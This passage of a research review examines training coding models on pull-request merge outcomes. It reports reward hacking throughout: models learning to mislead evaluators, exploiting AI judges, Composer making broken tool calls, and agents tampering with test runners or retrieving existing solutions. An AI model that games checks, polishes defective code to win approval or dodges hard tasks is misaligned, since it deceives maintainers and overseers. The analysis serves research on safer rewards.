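Three of the four models improved more with AgentPack than with the human commits. Human selection is only one possible reason. Agents' descriptions of their changes have a median length of 383 characters, compared with 57 in the main earlier dataset of human edits used for comparison. The small models were also learning from code written by much stronger ones. Zi and colleagues didn't try to separate these effects and didn't compare merged changes with unmerged ones. The results also don't show what would happen if a leading model trained on the output of agents no better than itself.

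Agents' code is getting harder to keep out of training data, or even to label. After 7 October 2025, GitHub stopped including commit messages in the public record of pushes. Zi and colleagues had found Claude Code's signature in those messages. Researchers can still retrieve them, but only with extra requests to GitHub.

### Reward models trained on merges

Companies that sell agents, such as Cognition, can often see what happens to the pull requests their agents open. They could easily train a reward model on these outcomes without telling anyone, so the lack of published examples doesn't show that nobody does it.

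The closest documented case is the critic that Wang and colleagues built from people's conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each of which starts with a user's request and ends when the agent says it has finished. They could link only 9,750 segments (6%) to a pull request with a known outcome. They gave every segment that contributed to the same pull request the same label, even if later work had replaced all of that segment's code.

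To get a more precise label, Wang and colleagues also calculated how much of each segment's code survived:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment wrote}}$$

This label measures how much of the agent's code lasted until the merge, whereas the survival studies of merged code tracked what happened afterwards. If the agent wrote 100 lines and the user deleted 40 before the merge, survival is 0.6. The label was available for only 5,349 segments.

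They trained critics on each label, with and without the 24 features of the agent's and user's behaviour. Each critic then chose one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench problem. The table covers the 148 problems where some attempts passed the tests and others failed. It shows the best of the survival-based critics that used the behaviour features.

| What the critic learned from | Problems solved by its choices |
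|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 57.9% |
| Merges | 57.1% |
| Survival | 63.6% |
| Merges and behaviour | 72.1% |
| Survival and behaviour | 73.8% |

The critic that learned only from merges did no better than chance at choosing code that passed the tests. Adding the behaviour features improved its choices a lot, and it then hardly mattered which outcome the critic had learned from. The first result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a reward model on merges alone with this amount of data, though merges may still contain useful information, since SWE-bench tests can't measure everything a user wants.

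Merges were also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The critic trained only on merges reached 0.64 on new conversations, and adding the behaviour features lowered this to 0.58. The best critic for survival reached 0.69. The researchers conclude that survival is the better training label. This seems plausible, but they tested each critic on its own kind of label, so the survival score could be higher partly because survival is easier to predict.

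Wang and colleagues also used a critic to select examples for fine-tuning. The original model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 233 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 231 after fine-tuning on randomly chosen segments and 239 after fine-tuning on the critic's choices, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It solved the most, 252, after fine-tuning on segments whose code had survived completely, selected without the critic. Wang and colleagues don't report using the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning.

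There is reason to doubt that a reward model trained on merge outcomes would work well as a reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues trained reward models on labels from tests and compared two early versions. The two were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the researchers used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other caused the training to collapse.

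The failed version had a lower AUC, 0.669 compared with 0.764, and its confidence was a worse guide to whether an attempt had succeeded. Choosing the best attempt only requires accurate scores at the top of the ranking, whereas reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score. The best critic from Wang and colleagues had an AUC of 0.62 on SWE-bench, lower than the failed version's, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of attempts.

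With better training, Shum and colleagues' reward model raised reinforcement learning results by 3 points over tests alone. They found that a reward model trained on fewer than 5,000 labelled attempts could become worse at choosing as the number of options grew, and that the improvement became reliable only above about 20,000. Wang and colleagues had 8,203 segments with merge labels for training.

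AIDev covers far more pull requests, but it doesn't record the steps agents took to produce them. A reward model could instead use only the finished pull request. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether somebody will merge a pull request or close it. The paper uses the classifier to study how review works, but a developer could use its predictions as a reward. The classifier uses only information available when the pull request opens and excludes CI results, so a model trained on its predictions would get the same reward whether or not the CI tests passed.

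## Would training on merges reward appearance over correctness?

It could, and the risk depends mainly on how many hidden defects reviewers catch. No one appears to have published an experiment that rewards a coding model for real merges and then counts the defects, so the evidence comes from a formal argument and studies of similar training.

### What the reward favours

Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning and sets the reward $R$ to 1 if a maintainer merges the model's pull request and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be the context, meaning the task and the repository, and let $y$ be the pull request, including its code, tests and description. The model writes $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and a maintainer then merges it with probability $m(x,y)$. The average reward is

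$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[m(x,y)\big]$$

Training moves the weights in the direction that increases $J$, called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make this pull request more likely. The reward minus the baseline $b(x)$ sets the direction and size of the step. If the baseline is the usual merge rate for that context, a merge makes similar pull requests more likely and a closure makes them less likely.

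Neither expression includes correctness, which affects training only to the extent that maintainers are more likely to merge correct code. Tidy formatting and confident descriptions affect training in the same way.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a precise condition for when training amplifies a trait. They studied models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any measurable trait of a response. Let $g$ be 1 if a pull request has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Under light training, the share of pull requests with the trait changes by about

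$$\beta \,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

where $r$ is the reward (here the merge probability) and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards it. The covariance is taken over the pull requests that the untrained model would write in the same context. A trait therefore spreads if pull requests that have it earn more on average than those that don't. The theorem describes an idealised process that balances reward against staying close to the original model, which real training only approximates.

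A hidden defect does not by itself make a pull request more likely to be merged, so training on merges makes hidden defects more common only if they tend to come with something maintainers like.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A "polished" change has tidy code and a clear, confident description, whether or not the code works. Half of pull requests get a review, and maintainers merge 95% of the others regardless of content. When a change has a hidden defect, reviewers find it 30% of the time and reject the change. If they see nothing wrong, they accept 95% of polished changes and 60% of plain ones.

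The chance that a maintainer merges a polished change with a hidden defect is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.81$$

For a plain change that is correct, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

The table compares this with a project that reviews everything and catches 80% of defects.

| Change | Half reviewed, 30% of defects caught | All reviewed, 80% of defects caught |
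|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 95% | 95% |
| Polished with a hidden defect | 81% | 19% |
| Plain and correct | 77.5% | 60% |
| Plain with a hidden defect | 68.5% | 12% |

Polished and correct changes are merged most often in both projects, so training would push a model towards them on any task where it can produce them. But on harder tasks, the model may not manage both. Suppose half of its attempts at a task are polished but defective, and the other half are plain but correct. In the idealised process that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With $\beta = 10$, the defective share would rise from 50% to 58% in the first project and fall below 2% in the second.

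More review wouldn't fix the first project by itself. Unreviewed changes merge at the same rate whatever they contain, so they cancel out of the comparison. The polished defective change comes out ahead whenever

$$0.95\,(1-c) > 0.60$$

where $c$ is the share of hidden defects that reviewers catch. This is true for any $c$ below about 37%. If the first project reviewed every pull request but still caught only 30% of defects, it would merge 66.5% of polished defective changes and 60% of plain correct ones, which doubles the gap.

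Even a gap of three percentage points can matter in training. Detecting it from raw merge outcomes with 80% probability would take about 2,450 pull requests of each kind, but a reward model that estimated merge probabilities perfectly would score every polished defective attempt slightly higher than every plain correct one. GRPO scores attempts relative to their group, so with four attempts of each kind, the defective ones would score +1 and the correct ones −1, just as if the defective code had passed a test and the correct code had failed.

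The effect is even stronger if a developer uses the reward model to choose the best of eight attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to be either kind, the reward model would choose a polished but defective one in 255 of 256 cases. A more accurate predictor of merges can therefore make the problem worse.

### Lenient repositories

Some repositories merge nearly everything agents send them, and how much this matters depends on the training method.

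In reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks, leniency mainly adds noise. Consider a repository that merges 95% of pull requests at random. The average update from it is

$$(0.95 - b)\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual outcomes still move the model. If the repository merges seven of eight attempts and closes one for no reason, GRPO gives the closed one a score of −2.6 and each of the others +0.4. But the unlucky attempt will be different each time, so with enough data these errors cancel out.

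Averaging doesn't remove a preference that reviewers share. If reviewers in many projects favour polish, more data only makes that preference clearer.

Another problem with fine-tuning on merged pull requests is that the filter changes how much the model learns from each repository. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two repositories each receive 1,000 agent pull requests, half of them defective. The lenient one merges 95% of sound and defective changes alike, while the strict one merges 70% of the sound changes and 10% of the defective ones.

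| Repository | Merged | Defective share of merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 950 | 50% |
| Strict | 400 | 12.5% |
| Both | 1,350 | 39% |

The lenient repository supplies 70% of the training examples, although its merges contain no information about quality. The imbalance in real repositories could be just as large. Qi and colleagues found that the repositories least open to agents' work accepted 33% of performance fixes, while the most open accepted 84%. If both groups received equal numbers of fixes, the most open repositories would supply 72% of the merged ones.

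The tilt towards easy tasks seems milder, at least for Codex. In the task-level figures from Rahman and colleagues, maintainers merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 81% of its new features. If a dataset began with equal numbers of each, keeping only the merged pull requests would make it 53% documentation. A model trained on it would get less practice on harder work, but it wouldn't learn to answer a bug report with documentation, because it learns what to write for a given task.

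#### When the model can avoid a task

Reinforcement learning is no longer protected against this kind of bias if the model can influence which tasks count. Suppose the developer uses an overall merge rate of 70% as the baseline for every task and ignores tasks that end without a pull request. Attempting a hard task with a 40% chance of a merge then scores $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$ on average, while declining it scores zero, so training would teach the model to decline such tasks.

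The developer could instead count every refusal as an unmerged pull request, with a score of −0.7. That removes the incentive to avoid hard tasks, but it also penalises the model for asking a question when the instructions are unclear. In practice, Cursor's Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls and asking unnecessary questions.

Letting an agent choose its own tasks would have a similar effect. Training would reward it for picking easy issues in lenient repositories, where its pull requests are most likely to be merged. If people assign the tasks, the agent might still learn to do only the easiest part of a broad request. This is an inference from the reward, and no published study appears to have tested it with merges.

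### Training a model to satisfy human evaluators

The closest experiment with human evaluators is now old and used a small model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its work, makes the model's mistakes harder for people to find.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a stand-in. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest, because evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

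Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

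The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, evaluators caught the fault in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

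When the reward required passing all the tests instead, the model's correctness improved and its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The trained model's code became harder to read, so the experiment doesn't quite show that training rewards polish. The code had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which left evaluators to rely on their simple tests. The evaluators only had to decide whether a program worked, whereas a maintainer can reject code for being hard to follow. Training on merges might therefore favour readable code with defects in places that reviewers rarely check.

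#### Problems with the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the study. The worst were in its other task, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed for an answer. The reward model didn't receive the stories, so it couldn't determine whether an answer was right.

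They fixed these faults in one version of the question-answering task, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They conclude that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original hacking, but this is less certain because in one of their tests, when they put the missing-information faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking didn't return.

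The programming experiment had milder faults. The software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result. They didn't rerun the programming training or the human evaluation.

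Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that truncation is common in popular training software, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either. The second point fairly describes many code reviews, but it doesn't excuse hiding the story from the model that had to answer the questions.

The programming result is still worth taking seriously, though it comes from one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, ten evaluators and an automatic stand-in for their approval. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. A merge by the person who ran the agent is more like user feedback than like a paid evaluator's verdict.

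### AI reviewers

Merges increasingly depend on AI reviewers too, and those reviewers miss many defects even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django at different effort settings. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests. Every patch had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

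| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

At low effort, the reviewers caught 22% to 35% of the wrong patches, which is below the 37% threshold in the worked example. At high effort they caught 49% to 55%, which is above it. The threshold depends on invented figures for polish, so this comparison only shows that real catch rates fall in a range where training on merges might or might not reward appearance over correctness.

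The true catch rates may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require what the stricter test checks, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. The reviewers didn't see the messages from the agents that wrote the patches, so the study measures how well reviewers find defects when the agents can't try to persuade them.

Presentation can change an AI judge's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two pieces of code, and changed the surrounding prompt while keeping the code the same. For one GPT-based judge comparing generated tests, a distracting cue reduced accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Cues that favoured the right answer often improved accuracy, so cues could sway the judges in either direction.

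*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes cues that an author could put in the code itself, such as a comment declaring the code correct. But some claims may have little effect. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling two AI judges that all the tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts.

#### Training against an AI judge

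Unlike these studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The Google DeepMind team trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with known answers. Its reward came from a weaker model, Flash Lite, which judged each solution without seeing the correct answer.

The rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn to exploit an AI judge in ordinary training. They are less certain to apply to code review, because a reviewer can run the code and a project's CI may already have tested it.

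Training can also make the explanation that comes with an answer less truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small models only for changing a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A pull request description is also meant to persuade, though a maintainer can check it against the code.

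A judge that only reads code may accept programs that can't run. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, tested a model trained with an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. About two-thirds of its answers weren't valid Python, and a strong AI judge accepted 60.56% of those. A model trained on test results produced almost as much invalid code, so the invalid code isn't evidence of reward hacking, and Fetanat couldn't find its cause. CI would catch most such errors before a merge, but if nothing runs the code, an AI judge's approval can be weak evidence that it works.

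### Do maintainers reward polish?

The worked example assumes that reviewers accept polished changes much more readily than plain ones. Evidence from GitHub gives limited support for this, since Qi and colleagues found that merged and rejected performance fixes by the same agent had similar descriptions. If reviewers accepted 80% of plain changes instead of 60%, they would need to catch only about 16% of hidden defects for plain, correct changes to be merged more often than polished, defective ones.

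However, Qi and colleagues measured only the variation that agents already produce. Training on merges would reinforce whatever gets pull requests merged, and could lead to more persuasive presentation than bold text or long descriptions.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that when maintainers rejected Claude Code pull requests for poor design, the pull requests often didn't explain why the agent had chosen that design. The study warns that reviewers may reject sound solutions because they can't follow the reasoning. Rewarding merges would then teach a model to explain itself, which would be an improvement if the explanations were true.

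Polish is often part of quality, because readable code is easier to check and to change later. METR's maintainers rejected some patches for being poorly written, even though they passed the tests. Tidy code can also be a clue to correctness if careful authors tend to write code that is both tidy and correct. But training can teach a model to polish everything it writes, and then polish no longer helps a reviewer tell its good changes from its bad ones.

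Some changes make code look better without improving it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to score better on a complexity measure. Small functions usually make code easier to follow, so a hurried reviewer might also mistake this for an improvement.

### Do people punish bad code?

Maintainers on GitHub seem to refuse many pull requests whose descriptions visibly don't match the code, which gives some support to Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users punish cheating. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 closed agent pull requests on whether their descriptions matched the changes. Maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. Among 432 full or partial mismatches that the researchers classified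 by hand, the most common kind was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

Most of that gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Maintainers merged only 3.4% of these, but many were probably abandoned drafts with a plan in the description and little or no code. Based on the study's figures, the other four agents together had merge rates of about 62% with a mismatch and 83% without one, which still looks like a penalty, but a much smaller one.

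The mismatch score is also crude. For example, it compares the length of the description with the size of the change, or a mention of tests with whether any test files changed. When the researchers checked the method against 600 hand-labelled pull requests, about a quarter of those it flagged weren't serious mismatches, and it missed almost half of the serious ones. It could easily miss a false claim that a fix makes the code 85 times faster. The result is therefore evidence that maintainers punish obvious misdescription, but it provides little evidence about subtle errors.

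Users may react harshly to a hidden defect, but by the time they find it, the maintainer has merged the change and the model has received its reward. Careful review before the merge would help, but many agent PRs never get it.

### Finding and fixing reward hacks

Developers can fix a reward once they notice that a model is exploiting it, as Cursor did with Composer. Broken tool calls and a falling rate of edits are easy to see in a company's logs, but a change with a hidden defect looks like a success there until someone finds the defect.

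Monitoring a model's internal activity may not reveal the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that did this. It recognised flawed code almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write it, but did little better than guessing when the model had learned to mislead evaluators through ordinary training.

Kenton and colleagues had more success when a second player criticised each answer before the judge decided. This critic earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. With the critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

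The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its objections grew longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem, so the researchers capped each objection at 150 words.

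## What would make a better training signal than a bare merge?

A better reward would depend mainly on whether the code works, with a smaller bonus for quality. Hidden tests, a repeat measurement of any promised benefit and an independent reviewer can each supply part of that reward. Cleaning up merge data is easier and removes some of the noise, but it can't reveal a defect that the original reviewer missed. A model could learn to exploit any of these rewards, so developers also need audits that play no part in training.

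### Dropping unreviewed merges

A developer can start by keeping only the merges that someone independent reviewed. This removes many merges that are weak evidence about the code. Among the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the person who ran the agent had merged 81% of Codex's, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. Of these 306 self-merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those fast merges had no written comment from a person.

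The filter discards a lot of data. If the person who ran the agent doesn't count as an independent reviewer, only about a quarter of merged agent PRs would pass the filter in the average project that Agarwal and colleagues examined. Maintainers also skip review more often for test changes than for bug fixes, so the training data would include fewer test changes.

A filter that removes unreviewed merges should also remove unreviewed rejections. Suppose maintainers merge 90 of 100 test changes, 70 of them without review, and close the other 10. If the developer drops the 70 unreviewed merges but keeps every closure, the apparent merge rate falls from 90% to 67%, and the model learns that test changes are unwelcome.

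Even with a perfect filter, training would still reward defects that reviewers overlook, as it did in the worked example.

### Treating silence as missing data

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* recommends treating unexplained closures separately or leaving them out when measuring agents. In training, this would keep a model from learning that correct code was wrong when the pull request was closed only because a maintainer was busy. For example, Devin opened a pull request to change how cal.com's availability page fetched its data, and nobody commented. Almost nine days later, Devin posted that it was closing the pull request for inactivity, and the pull request closed one second later.

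However, a model that loses nothing when people ignore it may learn to write changes that people ignore. This table uses invented numbers for two ways of writing the same change:

| | Short and clear | Long and hard to review |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 50% | 40% |
| Rejected with a reason | 40% | 10% |
| Closed silently | 10% | 50% |
| Average reward if silence scores 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average reward if silence is left out | 0.56 | 0.80 |

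Cursor's Composer exploited a similar gap when it learned to make broken tool calls. A compromise is to run and review a random sample of the silent closures. If 40% of the sampled changes of some kind are good, the unsampled silent closures of that kind could get a reward of 0.4. This takes much less time than reviewing every closure.

### Subtracting the expected merge rate

Another correction is to reward a merge only for the amount by which it beats expectations:

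$$A = R - \hat m(\text{repository}, \text{record}, \text{task})$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a merge and 0 for a closure, and $\hat m$ is the estimated probability that this repository would merge a typical pull request of this type from an agent with this record. Qi and colleagues define two useful inputs that rely only on decisions made before the pull request opened. One is the share of other agent PRs that the repository had merged, $M$, and the other is the number of earlier merges there by the same agent, $T$. A developer could combine them in a logistic model:

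$$\log\frac{\hat m}{1-\hat m} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 \log(1+T) + \beta_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose this model predicts that a lenient repository will merge 90% of documentation changes and a strict one will merge 35% of performance fixes. A documentation change in the lenient repository then scores +0.10 if merged and −0.90 if closed. A performance fix in the strict one scores +0.65 if merged and −0.35 if closed.

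This correction helps most when a developer trains on old pull requests from many repositories. In the earlier example, a lenient repository merged 95% of everything and a strict one merged 70% of sound changes and 10% of defective ones. Each received 500 sound and 500 defective changes, so the expected rates are 95% and 40%. The table adds up the corrected rewards:

| Changes | Merged | Closed | Total reward |
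|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, sound | 475 | 25 | 475 × 0.05 − 25 × 0.95 = 0 |
| Lenient, defective | 475 | 25 | 0 |
| Strict, sound | 350 | 150 | 350 × 0.60 − 150 × 0.40 = +150 |
| Strict, defective | 50 | 450 | 50 × 0.60 − 450 × 0.40 = −150 |

The lenient repository no longer has any influence on average, whereas it supplied most of the examples for fine-tuning on merges alone.

In reinforcement learning, the baseline usually comes from other attempts at the same task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, describe a leave-one-out version for $K$ attempts:

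$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Maintainers won't review eight versions of the same change, so an estimated merge rate has to substitute for the missing attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, using this estimate mainly reduces noise in the training signal.

The estimate will be poor for repositories with little history. Two merges out of two don't imply a 100% merge rate. One remedy is to add ten imaginary decisions at the overall average merge rate. If that average is 70%, the estimate becomes $(7+2)/(10+2)$, or 75%.

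Subtracting an agent's own merge record would be a mistake when comparing agents, because that record may reflect the agent's quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues avoided this by adjusting for the repository and estimating a separate effect for each agent.

The correction doesn't remove a preference for polish, because subtracting the same expected rate from polished and plain changes leaves the gap between them unchanged. A developer could include description length and other signs of polish in $\hat m$ so that they no longer raised the reward, but the model might then learn forms of persuasion that nobody had measured. An agent that chooses its own tasks could also look for easy issues that the formula scores as hard.

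### Waiting to see what happens

A delayed reward gives users time to find problems the reviewer missed. For example, a change could receive a reward of 1 only if maintainers merge it and nobody has to revert or repair it within 90 days.

By then, the model has changed. Cursor's five-hour training cycle could run 432 times in 90 days. Developers can try to correct for this by weighting each old attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the old model was. For long attempts, these weights become extreme. If the current model is 1% more likely to write each of 2,000 tokens, the whole attempt is about 440 million times as likely. Developers can cap the weights, but then the correction is incomplete.

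A more practical option is to use the old outcomes to train a reward model that can score new attempts immediately. The coding model would then train on its own recent work, although the reward model would have learned only from the kinds of defects that people had found in code from three months earlier. Developers could also use a 30-day window, but they would miss problems that take longer to appear.

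Labels based on later fixes or reverts also need checking. Looking for later fixes to the same files would have flagged 22.9% of merged agent PRs, but only 4.5% had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days. Reverts are easier to find, but Kraishan notes that searching commit messages misses code that people silently rewrite. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* doesn't use reverts as a main outcome because they can also come from a redesign or routine maintenance.

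A bigger problem is that code can survive because nobody uses it. Let $u$ be the chance that someone runs the faulty code during the waiting period, and $f$ the chance that they then find the fault and get it fixed. The defective change survives with probability

$$1 - uf$$

If $f$ is 60%, a defect survives 46% of the time in a feature with a 90% chance of use, and 97% of the time in an option with a 5% chance of use. Rewarding survival could therefore teach a model to put new behaviour behind settings that few people turn on, or to write code so tangled that nobody wants to change it. A developer could count survival only when there is evidence that people ran the code, but that evidence is usually in private logs.

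### Requiring the code to work first

Combining several checks in one reward makes it harder for a model to score well on appearance alone. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, recommends basing the main reward on the results of running the code whenever possible. Judgements of secondary qualities, such as readability, should preferably count only once the code is correct, because a quality checker has nothing to criticise in empty code or comments. In an experiment in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a model rewarded for code quality alone produced exactly this kind of output.

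A simple combined reward is

$$R = F + a\,q$$

where $F$ is 1 if the change works and 0 if it doesn't, and $q$ is a quality score between −1 and +1. If $a$ is below 0.5, every working change scores higher than every failing one, however tidy the failing one is.

#### Separating function from quality

Reviewers can give separate scores for correctness and style instead of only deciding whether to merge. The maintainers in METR's study did something similar when they gave a main reason for each rejection. An objection to a variable name would then reduce the reward slightly, while a bug would remove most of it. A company could pay reviewers to do this or ask its own users, but it can't expect volunteers on GitHub to do it.

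Wu and colleagues tested a related reward based on a model's comparisons of its own attempts at the same task. When an attempt failed the tests, their main version raised or lowered its reward by up to 0.15, so failures that made more progress scored higher. With the longer training run, this raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses of the same size didn't produce the same gain.

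A small bonus can still have a large effect. Suppose eight attempts all pass the tests, and four get a quality bonus of 0.05 while the other four get a penalty of 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so they score +1 and −1, the same as the polished and plain attempts in the worked example. The leave-one-out formula omits that division, so it gives scores of about +0.06 and −0.06.

#### Hidden tests

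Merged pull requests are a good source of hidden tests, even if the merge itself isn't a good reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that separates the tests in a merged pull request from the fix. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the new. An AI judge then looks for tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests check something the instructions don't ask for.

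Models still found ways around the tests. In 4.3% of attempts, an agent retrieved the existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. In another 8.3%, agents tampered with the software that ran the tests, though these attempts passed less often than average. After the team added the AI judge and began monitoring the agents' behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

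Monitoring can't help if the tests are too weak. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a second model to write tests that expose the coding model's mistakes. The coding model's reward averages its results on the new tests and on tests it failed before, so repeating old mistakes lowers its reward. The test writer also earns a reward for valid tests, since it could otherwise score well by writing tests that reject correct code.

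#### Re-running the promised benefit

If a pull request claims to make something faster, the training system can time it. But measuring only speed could reward changes that break the program. Qi and colleagues at least partly confirmed the claimed speedups of ten rejected fixes, and two of those fixes broke the program's behaviour. One, in a terminal tool called vibetunnel, cut the number of screen updates by 75% when output came in bursts, but froze the animation for four seconds when output was steady. The other made a browser tool 1.19 times as fast, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

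The system should check behaviour as well as speed, on workloads the agent didn't choose. It should also test whether the change delivers the benefit the user asked for, because an agent could avoid a check on its claims by making none. Some projects will still be too hard to run automatically.

### Learned verifiers

Reward models for code, also called learned verifiers, can tell apart attempts that all pass or all fail the tests, without running anything.

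Shum and colleagues built SWE-RM from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. It reads everything an agent did on a task and answers yes or no to whether the agent solved it. The score $v$ is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The reward for the coding model is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + v & \text{if the tests pass} \\ v & \text{if they fail} \\ -0.5 + v & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \end{cases}$$

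With this reward, the coding model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone. The gains also carried over to other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
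| A poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

A verifier is well calibrated if the changes it scores at 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. SWE-RM's average mismatch between score and success fell from 0.48 after training on 500 attempts to 0.07 after training on 100,000. It also needs a long context window, because a 32,000-token limit would have let it score only 12.5% of the attempts.

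SWE-RM was trained on test results, so its labels would not teach it about defects that the tests miss. Real outcomes could supply some of that information, but a verifier trained on them may not work for a different coding model. When Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on how much code survived until the merge, its choices were 7.0 points better than random for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8.1 points worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the behaviour features made it better than random for both. Working across models matters in reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the model that the verifier scores.

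#### Rubrics

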